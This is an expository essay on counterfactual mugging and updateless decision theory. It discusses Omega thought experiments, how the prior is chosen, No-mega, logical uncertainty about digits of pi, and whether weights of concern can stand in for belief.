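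In the main example, you wake up in 2100, and Omega explains that it kidnapped you and some friends in 2014 and put you all into suspension. Omega gives you a box with a red button. If you press it, Omega will torture you and your friends to death, and if you don't, you can all live out fairly normal and happy lives. (Benja later apologised for the torture and agreed that losing a dollar would have made the point just as well.) Omega adds that either humanity came safely through an intelligence explosion and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other situation, Omega would have woken you at the same time without giving you the button. If humanity is extinct, Omega won't let you and your friends restart it.

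Omega is almost always right, so humanity has almost certainly survived if you press the button and almost certainly died out if you don't. Benja considers it plainly wrong to press for that reason, even if you care about humanity far more than about yourself. Whether humanity survived was settled long ago, and pressing can't change it. Your policy affects only whether you come to harm and in which circumstances Omega gives you the button.

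To see how each method reaches its answer, suppose that survival and extinction were equally likely, that Omega errs 1 percent of the time, that survival is worth 1,000 and extinction 0, and that pressing reduces the value by 1. There are then four worlds, one for each combination of survival or extinction with a correct or wrong prediction. An agent disposed to press gets the button if humanity survived and Omega predicted correctly (probability 0.495), or if humanity died out and Omega erred (0.005). An agent disposed not to press gets it in the other two worlds.

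| How the agent counts | Press | Don't press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four worlds, by the prior | 499.5 | 500 |
| Only worlds where it holds the button, rescaled (ordinary updating) | 989 | 10 |
| Only worlds where it holds the button, not rescaled (pseudo-Bayesian) | 494.5 | 5 |

Under the prior, both policies get the same benefit from humanity's survival, and pressing loses half a point on average. The other two methods drop different worlds for different policies. They credit the agent that presses with living in a better world, although it has only changed which worlds it counts.

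One reader thought pressing the button was right, at least for anyone who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that the cases differ if you ask what to commit to beforehand. Committing to take one box leads the predictor to put money in it, whereas committing to press the button does nothing for humanity and leads Omega to give you the button in the worlds where humanity survived.

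The example counts against fewer kinds of updating agent than Benja suggests. An updating CDT agent wouldn't press, because its beliefs about humanity stay the same whichever act it considers, and pressing only causes harm. The problem comes from calculating a separate probability of survival for each policy, as an EDT agent does when it treats its choice as evidence. DiGiovanni, who defends updating EDT, thinks there are good reasons to accept its verdicts in some other cases of this type.

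Benja also mentions another update rule, which excludes a world only if no policy would lead the agent to face its present choice there. In the button case this excludes nothing, so the agent compares 499.5 with 500 and doesn't press. In the mugging, no policy leads to the agent seeing tails in the heads world, so it excludes heads and refuses to pay. Benja dismisses this rule as ad hoc because its verdict could depend on which actions count as available. That complaint is fair, but the rule still shows that an agent can refuse Omega without being committed to pressing the button.

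The objections specific to the pseudo-Bayesian theory are stronger. Someone who really had the preferences it describes would be indifferent to a version of themselves who was exactly the same until five seconds ago and never received a button. Benja thinks hardly anyone is like that. If the theory is only a mathematical device for expressing updating, it needs a value for worlds where the agent doesn't exist. It sets this value at zero, but ordinary updating has no such quantity.

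The agent's choice can depend on where the zero of utility is set. Suppose that Omega creates an agent if it predicts that the agent will press some button, and its predictions are correct 99 percent of the time. Life is worth 10 to the agent, and pressing reduces that by 1. The pseudo-Bayesian agent values pressing at 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 and not pressing at 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, so it presses. Subtracting 20 from every utility would make no difference in standard decision theory, but here it reverses the choice. Life with pressing is then worth −11 and life without it −10. Since the theory still puts non-existence at zero, pressing comes to −10.89 and not pressing to −0.10, so the agent doesn't press. An agent that updates by the naive method prefers not to press in both versions, because it already exists and pressing only lowers its utility.

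Dropping a world from one's beliefs can lead to different choices than dropping it from one's concern. Beliefs must sum to one, so an agent that drops a world from them has to rescale the rest, while weights of concern can stay as they are. This difference matters only when the agent's policy affects where the agent exists. In such cases the rescaling argument also fails for an updating agent, because the total it divides by varies with the policy. In the standard mugging, the policy has no such effect as long as Omega's prediction creates no conscious copy.

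### Concern for one's own future branches

A better-known theory also treats probabilities as amounts of concern, but for worlds that all exist, the branches of the many-worlds (or Everett) interpretation of quantum mechanics. Nesov's postscript excludes this interpretation from the mugging. If every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch, it is hard to see what the probability of a result could be.

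Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that the probability of a measurement result is how much a rational person cares about the branch containing that result. She describes Alice, who is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down. One of Alice's successors will see up and another will see down. Alice knows this, so Greaves thinks she has nothing to be uncertain about. But she has reason to care about both successors, for the same reason that anyone cares about their future self. Quantum theory attaches a number called an amplitude to each branch, and Greaves holds that one should care about branches in proportion to the squared size of their amplitudes.

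In another example, someone can sign a form before a measurement like Alice's. If they sign, their spin-up successor has to eat olives, which they hate, and their spin-down successor gets chocolate. If they don't sign, neither successor eats anything. Suppose eating nothing is exactly halfway in value between olives and chocolate. Then they should sign if they care more about the spin-down successor, just as an ordinary gambler would sign if they thought spin down was more likely. Greaves thinks whether to call these weights probabilities is a verbal question, since on her view a probability is whatever plays this role in rational action.

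After the measurement but before she reads the result, each successor doesn't know which of the two she is, so she is uncertain in the ordinary way. The 0.5 that measured Alice's concern for a branch can then serve as the successor's degree of belief that she is in it. When she reads the result, that belief goes to zero or one.

Greaves doesn't directly address concern for the other branch once it has split off, but the reason she gives for caring applies only to the future. Each successor continues the life of the earlier Alice, but the two aren't the same person, and neither has the other in her future. If Omega tossed a quantum coin, Alice would care equally about both branches beforehand and would want the successor who sees tails to pay. That successor might still give up $100 out of kindness to the woman in the other branch, but she can't do it for the sake of her own future.

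This theory assigns weights of concern but gives no reason to keep them once a branch has split off, even though the woman in the heads branch is as real as the one facing Omega.

Greaves also wants Alice to learn from experiments in the normal way, by conditionalizing her belief in quantum mechanics on the results. To support this, Greaves adapts a familiar argument about betting. Before a measurement, Alice's concern for each branch sets the odds at which she will bet. If she then revises her belief in a theory by some other rule, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that loses money in every branch. Greaves finds it worrying that the argument has no force against someone who insists the result is irrelevant and keeps all their old beliefs. An updateless agent similarly keeps its old weights when it ranks policies, but it still notices results and acts on them.

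### Caring somewhat less

All the agents so far either give the heads term full weight or delete it. In a comment on Benja's theory, Dai asked about agents in between, who care less about worlds they don't exist in but still care somewhat about those worlds.

Suppose that a world keeps a fraction k of its weight after the evidence excludes it. An updating agent has k = 0 and an updateless agent has k = 1. In the standard mugging, paying after tails is worth

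0.5 × k × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100

which is positive if k is above 0.01. An agent that loses 98 percent of its concern for the heads world on seeing tails will still pay. Nesov's lopsided payoffs therefore make the mugging a poor test of whether somebody is fully updateless.

Dai proposed a version with a much smaller prize, in which the agent wins $101 on heads and loses $100 on tails. A fully updateless agent still pays, for an average gain of $0.50. But the agent now pays only if k is above 100/101, or about 0.99, so even a slight loss of concern makes it refuse.

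| Fraction kept | Paying in the standard mugging | Paying in Dai's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0 | −$50 | −$50 |
| k = 0.5 | +$2,450 | −$24.75 |
| k = 1 | +$4,950 | +$0.50 |

An agent with partial concern still has a reason to bind itself. Before the toss, it would accept any deal whose prize for being a payer was more than $100. After tails, it would pay only if the prize were more than $100/k. With k = 0.5, it would want to bind itself to pay for any prize between $100 and $200, because it would otherwise refuse after tails. This range shrinks as k approaches 1, and at k = 1 the agent has no reason to bind itself.

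Dai also suggested that a person's concern for others might be updateless while their concern for themselves changed with what they observed. Suppose that after tails a person no longer cares about their own comfort in the heads world but cares as much as ever about other people there. If they would have given a share s of the $10,000 to a hospital, and valued that money as highly as money for themselves, they pay when s is above 1 percent. In Dai's version, they would pay only if they would have given away almost the whole prize.

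He took these possibilities seriously because selfishness posed a difficulty. Two copies of a person can run the same program and differ only in what they see, such as a red room or a green room. If they are selfish, each wants good things for the person in its own room. In Dai's 2009 design, both copies would have the same utility function over whole histories, so they would want the same things. That function could favour whoever was in the red room, but then the copy in the green room would work for the other's benefit. For each copy to favour itself, its values have to depend on what it observes.

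That raises the question of whether selfish values must change with observation, and whether people should want them to. Dai pointed out that an agent that expects its later selves to turn against its present aims has a reason to become updateless and give up such values. If most agents in the universe descend from agents that did this, few will update or be selfish in this sense. He found it strange that updating, if correct, would be so rare. DiGiovanni didn't find it strange, because those agents don't update only as a result of being bound by their predecessors. He isn't bound in that way, so he sees no reason to copy them. Dai allowed that updating might be right for people with selfish values, who would be a small minority, but he left open whether people ought to have such values.

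### What a paying agent might be thinking

The weights can mean different things even among agents that keep the full heads term. In *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister describes three ways to imagine what an agent is thinking when it hands Omega the money.

- It thinks that all possible worlds are equally real, and that it is acting in all of them at once. It accepts a loss in one for the sake of a larger gain in another.
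- It thinks that only one world is actual, but it goes on caring about the others as much as it ever did. After paying, it is glad that in a merely possible world Omega gave it $10,000.
- It thinks that only one world is actual and cares about no other. It pays because paying is right, and "right" means whatever scores highest on a fixed function that its builder gave it.

All three agents pay, and they would make the same choice in every other problem, because they rank policies with the same function. Only the first two need to care about a world they know they are not in.

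McAllister prefers the third description and compares such an agent to a deontologist, someone who judges acts by duties or rules instead of consequences. The weights in the agent's function no longer represent its beliefs, so it can learn in the ordinary way that the coin landed tails and that the heads world is impossible. McAllister thinks such learning is harder to make sense of in an agent that treats worlds it has ruled out just as it did before.

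It also follows that nobody can really mug this agent. If all it wants is to do the right thing, it loses nothing it values when Omega takes its $100. A "true" counterfactual mugging would have to ask for utility instead of dollars, and an agent that gets all its utility from acting rightly can't hand any over.

One reader objected that deontologists usually care about rights, virtues or moral laws, while an updateless agent's function might contain nothing of the kind. McAllister replied that an agent with strange principles is still easier to understand than one that cares no more about the actual world than about the others. He offered a way to picture the agent and didn't claim it showed what such an agent really thinks.

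The deontologist is close to being an updating agent with an unusual goal. It knows that the coin landed tails, it cares only about the tails world, and it pays because it values acting rightly there, much as Schwarz's blackmail victim, out of pride, refuses to pay. Its definition of "right" still includes the heads term. If asked why that definition should include a payment in a world it considers impossible, the agent could say only that its builder had wanted it to. The builder had a good reason, since the coin hadn't landed when the agent was being designed. A person who has just seen tails can't give that answer, because nobody designed them to profit from Omega's game.

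DiGiovanni asks why anyone should decide as if they were still in a position they have left. Someone who still cares about the heads world can answer that they know where they are and are paying for the sake of that other world. This concern gives them a motive to pay that the odds before the toss alone don't provide.

The answer works only for people who have that concern. *PSA*, a short forum post about how to weigh all possible realities, contains the complaint that a caring measure seems "a bit unmotivated", because probabilities, or existence itself, shouldn't depend entirely on what we want. This complaint has less force against someone who accepts that the coin landed tails and uses weights of concern only to rank policies. They still have to explain why their concern shouldn't narrow to the outcome they know happened. Dai's design assumes that it doesn't. An agent whose concern does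 narrow will wish beforehand that it wouldn't, if it expects to meet Omega. But after tails it no longer wants what paying was supposed to achieve, and it has neither contradicted itself nor misjudged any fact.

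## Which prior supplies the weights

An agent that still cares about the heads world after seeing tails needs to know how much to care. So far the weight has been 0.5, the probability that a fair coin lands heads, judged before the toss. But an agent assigns different probabilities at different times, and an updateless agent has to pick one set and keep it.

If heads has a weight of p, a policy of paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100 dollars. This is positive only if p is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. Suppose that after the toss, but before Omega approaches the agent, a witness reports that the coin landed tails. The weight on heads then depends on whether the agent fixed its prior before or after hearing the report and, if after, on how reliable the witness is.

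| When the agent fixes its prior | Weight on heads | Value of paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the toss | 0.5 | +$4,950 |
| After the report, from a witness who is right 99% of the time | 0.01 | +$1 |
| After the report, from a witness who is right 99.5% of the time | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| After Omega says the coin landed tails | 0 | −$100 |

All four agents keep their weights whatever they learn later, and two of them refuse to pay Omega. So people who say that an updateless agent pays are assuming that its prior was set before it knew much about the coin.

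### Choosing the moment

For a machine, the obvious prior is whatever its builder believed when making it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it), describes an updateless AI's prior as a record of how much its creator cares about different ways the physical world could be. Using the builder's beliefs suits a builder who will receive whatever the agent earns. But those beliefs already reflect things the builder has learned. Someone who sees a coin land tails on Monday and builds an agent on Tuesday will build one that refuses to pay over Monday's coin, though on Sunday the same person would have wanted an agent that paid. If the agent should act on Tuesday's odds despite what it learns on Wednesday, it is hard to see why it shouldn't act on Sunday's odds despite what its builder learned on Monday.

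Evolution is the only builder people have, and Dai's remarks in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* imply that appealing to it only raises the question of what prior evolution should have had.

A second candidate is the agent's beliefs when it first reflects on how to make decisions. The agent can at least find out what those beliefs are. But someone who had never thought about how to make decisions until Omega spoke to them would start with a weight of zero on heads. They could resolve never to update again and still keep their $100. Nesov's story could easily be about such a person, since the person in it first hears of the game after the toss.

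One reader of Slepnev's post found it inelegant for an agent's weights to depend on an arbitrary date. Two updateless agents might fail to cooperate merely because they had fixed their weights at different times, and the reader hoped that such cases would suggest a more general principle. Someone replied that preferences with a fixed date are already dynamically consistent, but this is true of any date, so consistency gives the agent no reason to choose one date over another.

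Going back to a state of total ignorance would avoid the choice of an arbitrary date, but Dai objected that nobody can write down such a state without putting some information into it. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* in 2023, a researcher working on a related theory argued that no prior is uniquely correct. An agent tends to do well in the worlds to which its prior gives more weight, so no prior is best in every world. The researcher hoped only to identify a class of acceptable priors that agree up to a constant factor, meaning that no world gets more than, say, 100 times as much weight from one of them as from another. Dai said he would find it pretty unsatisfying if the choice turned out to be subjective or arbitrary.

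A constant-factor difference between priors may not matter much to an updating agent, because enough evidence can outweigh it. An updateless agent never uses evidence to correct its weights. If one acceptable prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.005, an updateless agent with the first prior pays Omega and one with the second refuses, and nothing either of them sees will bring them into agreement.

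### The coin and the urn

The problem of timing doesn't show up with a fair coin, because anyone who knows only that the coin is fair gives the same odds on every day before the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* therefore replaces the coin with an urn containing one marble, either red or blue. If the marble is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided you would have given up 1,000 units had it been blue. Omega looks, sees a blue marble and asks you to give up the 1,000 units.

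You have spent years investigating the marble's colour, and your estimate has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have been betting on the colour in a prediction market, where the price gives a rough probability. Omega shows you a chart of the prices. Which probability should you use?

Since the gain and the loss are equal, a policy of paying is worthwhile only if red has a weight above 0.5. Suppose you gave red 60 percent at age thirty and 40 percent at age fifty. The policy is worth 200 units by the earlier estimate and −200 by the later one. In the original problem, both estimates would be far above the threshold of 1/101, so you wouldn't need to choose between them.

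One reader thought you should, as usual, do the best you can with all the information you have. Another similarly said you should use the probability you believe now, since it already takes account of your past estimates. But your current information includes what Omega has just told you, and if you believe that, the probability of red is zero.

A reply to the first reader explained why the usual answer doesn't work for someone who wants to pay. Normally a probability takes into account all the facts that led you to ask the question. Here you need the probability of red given that there was a marble, but not given that Omega has come to collect. The reader then wondered whether the urn differed from the coin because its contents were settled long ago, perhaps by some deterministic process. The reply was that a marble placed in advance is just as random as a tossed coin for someone who doesn't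 know the result. Looking into the urn after Omega has revealed the colour clearly doesn't count, but it is hard to decide which partial information does.

The same reply compared this with hindsight bias in legal practice. A court deciding whether a driver was careless should ask how likely an accident looked beforehand, even though everyone now knows that one happened. The comparison is helpful, but the court can use the obvious moment, when the driver acted. In the urn problem, you did nothing before Omega arrived, so you have no past action to fix which moment to use.

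### No-mega

An agent that uses a prior from before it knew how the coin landed may also have to set aside its knowledge that it has met Omega. It then has to consider No-mega, a being from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega.

The commenter who invented No-mega imagined a box labeled with the probability q that No-mega will come out when you open it. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before you open the box, the earlier limit applies, so being a payer is better only if q is below about 0.33. (Another commenter, using a prize only ten times as large as the payment, found a limit of 9/29, or about 0.31.) However large both prizes are, the limit stays below a third, because No-mega rewards every refuser it meets, while Omega rewards a payer only after heads.

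Yudkowsky answered that he would have no reason to take No-mega into account if he didn't know about it. He would get its money only if it asked what he would do knowing that it existed. An updateless agent that can read the number on the box does as well as possible by that number. So No-mega shows that UDT can recommend refusing, but not that UDT makes a mistake by its own standard.

No-mega acts on what you would do if you met Omega, so your policy for meeting Omega matters even in worlds where you never do. An updateless agent can't easily dismiss this, because its answer after tails matters in the heads world for the same reason. The commenter who calculated 9/29 first thought that No-mega was irrelevant to how one should treat Omega, because a policy for meeting Omega could matter only in worlds where Omega exists, but later saw the error.

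Another reply introduced a third being, Metanomega, which rewards people who would have paid Omega. If the agent thinks Metanomega is about as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and the choice depends only on Omega's coin flip. If all the prizes are $10,000, being a payer is still better as long as No-mega's probability exceeds Metanomega's by less than about half of Omega's probability.

A reply to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a forum post about the exchange, gives a more general answer. Although people specify the agent's prior in a thought experiment, a real agent would use some very broad prior. It would pay a mugger because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. The post's author accepted this but said that nobody knows nearly enough to work out which policy UDT would choose for a given prior, and so doubted that UDT is useful.

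An updating agent facing Omega can ignore the possibilities that its evidence has excluded, which is nearly all of them. An updateless agent with a broad prior has a much harder task, because to justify handing over $100 it has to compare all the beings that might have rewarded or punished it for doing so, including those it is now certain it will never meet.

Another commenter under the post thought that this took thought experiments too literally, since they are meant to test particular features of a decision theory. The commenter argued that we stipulate Omega's trustworthiness to leave out other possibilities, and that if an agent's prior happened to favour anti-muggers, we should just change the example. The author replied that Omega's trustworthiness can influence the agent only after they have met. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, why shouldn't it also update on the coin? If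 it doesn't update, only its original prior matters, and that prior might favour No-mega.

The table shows what happens if No-mega and Omega started out equally likely.

| What the agent takes into account | Being a payer | Being a refuser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither that it has met Omega nor how the coin landed | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| That it has met Omega, but not how the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 |
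| Both | −$100 | $0 |

Only the middle row favours paying. It is the natural one for studying the mugging because it keeps exactly the facts that define the game. But that justifies the analyst's choice, and the agent still needs its own reason to keep what it learned from Omega about the rules of the game while ignoring what it learned about how the coin landed.

### A digit of pi

A coin can land either way, so it is reasonable for a prior to give weight to both outcomes. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega finds that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay the $100 on learning that the digit was even.

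The digit could never have been odd, but an agent that hasn't calculated it doesn't know that. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski describe this as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs, or about computations. For an agent that can't do the calculation, a weight of 0.5 on "odd" seems as sensible as 0.5 on heads, and it would be a good basis for betting.

Strictly speaking, this breaks the rules of probability. The axioms of arithmetic determine every digit of pi, so an agent that is certain of the axioms should also be certain of the digit. One reader of Slepnev's post answered that the assignment is consistent with what the agent knows and compared it with the confidence early physicists had in Newton's laws. The comparison isn't exact, because a world that obeyed Newton's laws would not be contradictory. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* says that being uncertain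 about logical consequences means giving probability to inconsistent possibilities.

The caring reading is harder to apply here than it was to the coin. Someone who cares about the heads world cares about something that could have happened. Another reader of Slepnev's post thought the idea of a "logical prior" over statements was confused, because an agent can care about abstract structures but not about the statements that describe them. If no structure has an odd digit in that place, it isn't clear what an agent that gives weight to one would care about.

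In the discussion that prompted Nesov's post, Dai argued that an agent able to compute the digit should act on the result. Suppose the agent computes the digit and pays only if the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, Omega works through the agent's reasoning, finds that the agent computes an odd digit and pays, and rewards it. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. The agent does well in both cases, so Dai saw no reason for it to ignore its calculation.

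Nesov replied that this misdescribes Omega's prediction. Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. So when the digit is odd, Omega changes the result of the calculation to "even" in a copy of the agent's program and runs the copy from there. A copy of Dai's agent would refuse, so the agent would get nothing. Before anyone calculates the digit, the policies compare as follows, with equal weights on odd and even.

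| Policy | Omega lets the copy compute the digit | Omega changes the result to "even" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay whatever the digit turns out to be | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Compute the digit and pay only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

So Dai's argument is right about one kind of Omega and wrong about the other. A reader questioned whether the second kind makes sense by asking what Omega would do if the game depended on whether the number 1 was even. With a coin, "What would you do if you saw tails?" has a definite answer, which Omega can find by running the agent's program on that input. The reader argued that "What would you do if 1 were even?" has no such answer, and neither does the question about pi, so the result depends on how someone programmed Omega. Nesov thought the pi question was easier than the question about 1, because an agent's knowledge of one remote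 digit comes from a single calculation, which Omega can easily replace, while the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything the agent thinks.

Dai then suggested another way for the agent to reach the same choice. If Omega sometimes alters copies of the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is an altered copy. Either its calculation is correct or Omega planted the result, so the agent should act as if it didn't know the digit. It can then pay without supposing that a truth of arithmetic could have been false.

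(One can also avoid false arithmetic by having Omega choose which digit to ask about at random. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so the choice of position does the same job as the toss of a coin.)

### Which truths the prior contains

Slepnev's post contains an argument for paying even after the agent has calculated the digit. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega in its place, and the AI will receive whatever the program earns. The game depends on the millionth digit of pi, which the program will be able to compute but the AI can't. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 accepts the bet, so it writes a program that will pay even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

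Slepnev found this startling but saw no easy way to reject it. If the AI would want its successor to pay, and wants its own later self to act the same way, it seems to need fixed weights on mathematical statements as well as physical events. It then has to keep those weights even after proving some of the statements false.

An updateless agent can't start out ignorant of all mathematics. A commenter noted that if the game depended on whether 1 = 1, even a CDT agent would have worked out the answer beforehand and would never have bound itself to pay. The prior should presumably contain that truth already. Yet an agent may have done any amount of calculation before it fixes its prior. Suppose two agents of the same design become updateless and fix their priors in the same minute, but one has worked out 9,000 digits of pi and the other 11,000. If Omega asks them for $100 because the 10,000th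 digit is 8, the first pays and the second refuses.

A prior that contains too little mathematics causes a different problem. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes an agent that can follow only short proofs. Its decision to pay looks like a success, but it pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. An agent too weak to determine the digit usually can't work out what depends on it either.

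*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) reports an attempt by Slepnev and the researcher Paul Christiano to construct a suitable prior. They wanted an agent that would pay in the mugging but would still calculate the relevant digit of pi before taking an ordinary bet on it. Their prior gives weights to theories such as "standard arithmetic, and the billionth digit of pi is even" and "standard arithmetic, and the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these is inconsistent, but the agent's creators don't know which. The agent estimates each option's value by sampling random proofs within each theory. It chooses which program to run next, instead of choosing an answer directly, so that it can calculate when that is useful.

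The method covers how to use the weights, but someone still has to supply them. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposes a different prior for this purpose. Using a very broad prior doesn't solve the problem either. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers an agent that gives more weight to sequences that a short program can produce. A short program can produce the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time before departing from it needs a longer one. The agent therefore already favours the correct digit and can't treat it as a coin flip, even if nobody has taught it any arithmetic. In his 2023 list of open problems, Dai still considered it unclear how to make the most obvious version of this idea work.

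A possible compromise is to let calculations, but not observations, change the weights. An agent that does this never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it refuses to pay Omega when the bet is on a digit of pi, unless it committed to paying beforehand. It also has to distinguish calculations from observations. A reader of Slepnev's post imagined a safe that opens once you solve a certain mathematical problem. Until you solve it, your ignorance of the answer feels just like your ignorance of what is in the safe. And someone who reads a digit of pi off a calculator both makes an observation and learns the result of a calculation.

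## Whether weights of concern can describe ordinary learning

Most learning happens outside puzzles about Omega or a disputed digit of pi, as when a doctor reads a test result and becomes more confident that her patient is ill. She doesn't care any more or less about him, or about anybody else, as a result. If her prior weights measure concern, it is hard to say what she has just done with them, so the caring reading seems to get ordinary learning wrong.

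Its defenders can begin with a proof that, in cases like hers, an agent that never changes its weights acts exactly like an updating agent.

### Why the two methods usually agree

Let P(w) be the prior weight of world w. In each world the agent makes exactly one of the observations E1, E2, …, En, and which one it makes doesn't depend on its policy. A policy π assigns an action π(E) to each observation. In a separable problem, the payoff in a world depends only on what the agent does after the observation it makes there, so we can write u(w, a) for the payoff in w of doing a. The prior expected utility of a policy is

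EU(π) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × u(w, π(the observation made in w))

Now group the worlds by observation. Let G1(a) be the sum of P(w) × u(w, a) over the worlds where the agent observes E1, and define G2 and the rest in the same way. Then

EU(π) = G1(π(E1)) + G2(π(E2)) + … + Gn(π(En))

Each action appears in only one group, so the agent gets the best policy by finding the action that maximizes G1, then the one that maximizes G2, and so on. An updating agent that has observed E1 also calculates G1, but first divides every weight by P(E1), the total weight of the worlds where it makes that observation. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change how the actions rank, so both agents choose the same one, or are indifferent between the same ones.

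Peter M. Brown published essentially this argument in 1976, as a defence of updating. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, sets out a version in which the agent chooses between rules for revising its credences. A rule's value in a world is the value of the action the agent takes there based on its revised credences. Brown's theorem is that no rule has a higher prior expected utility than conditionalization. Dai's side can use the same algebra to claim that an agent loses nothing by not updating.

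In the mugging, the worlds still fall into two groups, but the value of each now depends on the action after tails, so maximizing each group separately no longer works. In the tails group alone, refusing is better by $50, but paying adds $5,000 (0.5 × 10,000) in the heads group. In Pettigrew's version of the theorem, the utility function covers an action taken after E1 only in worlds where E1 is true, so it cannot include this $5,000.

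Updating also handles many problems that aren't separable. As *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* points out, a player who makes several moves can update and work backwards from the last one, even when the payoffs of the moves interact. This works if the game is sure to end, the player forgets nothing, and nobody responds to a move the player hasn't made yet.

In the doctor's case, suppose that 10 percent of patients like hers are ill, and that the test is positive for 90 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the well. Treatment is worth +100 to someone who is ill and −20 to someone who is well, and no treatment is worth 0 to either.

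| Test result | Value of treating, by the prior | Value of treating, after updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.09 × 100 − 0.09 × 20 = +7.2 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = +40 |
| Negative | 0.01 × 100 − 0.81 × 20 = −15.2 | about −18.5 |

The 40 is the 7.2 divided by 0.18, the total weight of the worlds with a positive test. Treating only after a positive test is worth 7.2, treating nobody 0, and treating everybody −8. An updateless doctor therefore chooses to treat only after a positive test, and an updating doctor ends up following the same policy by deciding after each result.

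After a positive test, the updateless doctor still gives a weight of 0.82 to the worlds where the test was negative. But nothing she does after a positive result affects those worlds. On the caring reading, she has learned which worlds her present choice can affect.

### Prediction, accuracy and surprise

The doctor uses her 50 percent probability for more than deciding on treatment. She expects about half the patients with this result to turn out ill, and she would be surprised if twenty in a row were healthy. If her patient is tired, the likely illness helps explain why.

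Her credence can also be more or less accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if he isn't. If half the patients who test positive are ill, a doctor who says 50 percent has an average error of 0.25, and one who keeps saying 10 percent has an average error of 0.41. Concern can't be measured this way, because someone who cares a lot about the worlds where the patient is ill is no closer to the truth than someone who doesn't.

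One reply treats a forecast as another action. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that forecasts draws from an urn and receives a logarithmic score, which is also a standard measure of surprise. In Dai's sample run, the agent gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and loses one point. On the seventh draw it gives red 1/4 and loses two points when the last red ball comes out. It then gives red a probability of 0 for the three remaining balls, all white, and loses nothing more. Dai adds that an agent could find roughly the right forecasts by brute force, trying random rules for turning past draws into forecasts and seeing which has the best average score.

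The urn agent forecasts well because it gives equal weight to orders that are equally likely. A second doctor might care twice as much as the first about worlds where the patient is ill. After a positive test, she gives the ill worlds twice the weight of the well worlds, so the forecast that scores best by her weights is 2/3. Only half of the patients who test positive are ill, so her forecast is too high, even though she may be entitled to care more about the ill.

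The alternative is to keep two sets of numbers, a posterior for predicting and the prior for choosing policies. A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* came close to asking for this. The commenter described an altruist who has seen tails but still cares about the heads worlds. This person surely gives a probability near 1 to tails in their own world, and the commenter asked what that number means if probabilities are amounts of concern. The commenter's guess was that a probability combines how much one cares about a world with how far one can influence it. That works for the doctor, but not in the mugging. An altruist facing Omega cares about the heads world and can influence it, but is still certain that the coin landed tails, so that certainty has to be a belief.

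*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* defends UDT but also argues for probabilities of this independent kind. AlephNeil holds that once a player's strategy is fixed, how likely the player is to be in one position or another doesn't depend on what the player wants. His method gives Sleeping Beauty a probability of 1/3 for heads. A commenter replied that probability can be defined that way, but that its purpose is to serve as half of a decision theory, and that when there are copies of the agent, the useful numbers depend more than usual on the agent's preferences.

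Giving an updateless agent a separate posterior means conceding that concern can't replace belief. Dai's reading was a proposal about what probabilities are, and at least some of this agent's probabilities are ordinary beliefs. But learning still need not change how the agent ranks policies. "Learning changes what we believe, not what we care about" describes this agent well, since after tails it is certain of tails and cares about heads as much as before. The slogan is more awkward for someone who reads the weights as concern and drops the heads term, because that person's concerns do change with the evidence.

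It remains unclear why the posterior should come from the weights of concern. A believer gets the 50 percent from earlier beliefs about illness and the test. A carer's two weights of 0.09 measure how much two groups of worlds matter to her, and their ratio will match the proportion of ill patients only if she originally set the weights by likelihood. We can't tell from the doctor's choices whether she did, because rescaling weights and utilities together leaves every choice the same.

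### Caring only about pleasant worlds

Before asking Dai why people shouldn't put all their weight on wonderful worlds, the reader said that if prior probabilities measure how much someone cares about each world, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste. He added that he would find a world with a god in it more pleasant.

He was not satisfied with Dai's answer that the starting weights belong to moral philosophy. He asked why he should spend effort on worlds that are hard to improve when there are presumably infinitely many where everything turns out as he wants. He added that there are also worlds where people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they have covered in red paint. He thought the preference for simple worlds, which science relies on, was alien to the human mind. He used to accept it because it works, but he had assumed it works because the real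 world is simple.

Dai replied that the reader was treating wishful weights as the natural ones, as if people needed an argument to give them up, and he thought this implausible. On his account, part of the brain rewards people for expecting good things, even when they reason badly to get there. A wishful thinker has the same weights as everybody else but miscalculates what follows from them. He then asked whether the reader would really start buying lottery tickets.

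Another commenter thought the whole interpretation bizarre, because caring about living until tomorrow doesn't normally mean giving a probability of zero to dying first. Someone who did assign that probability would have no reason to avoid stepping in front of a bus.

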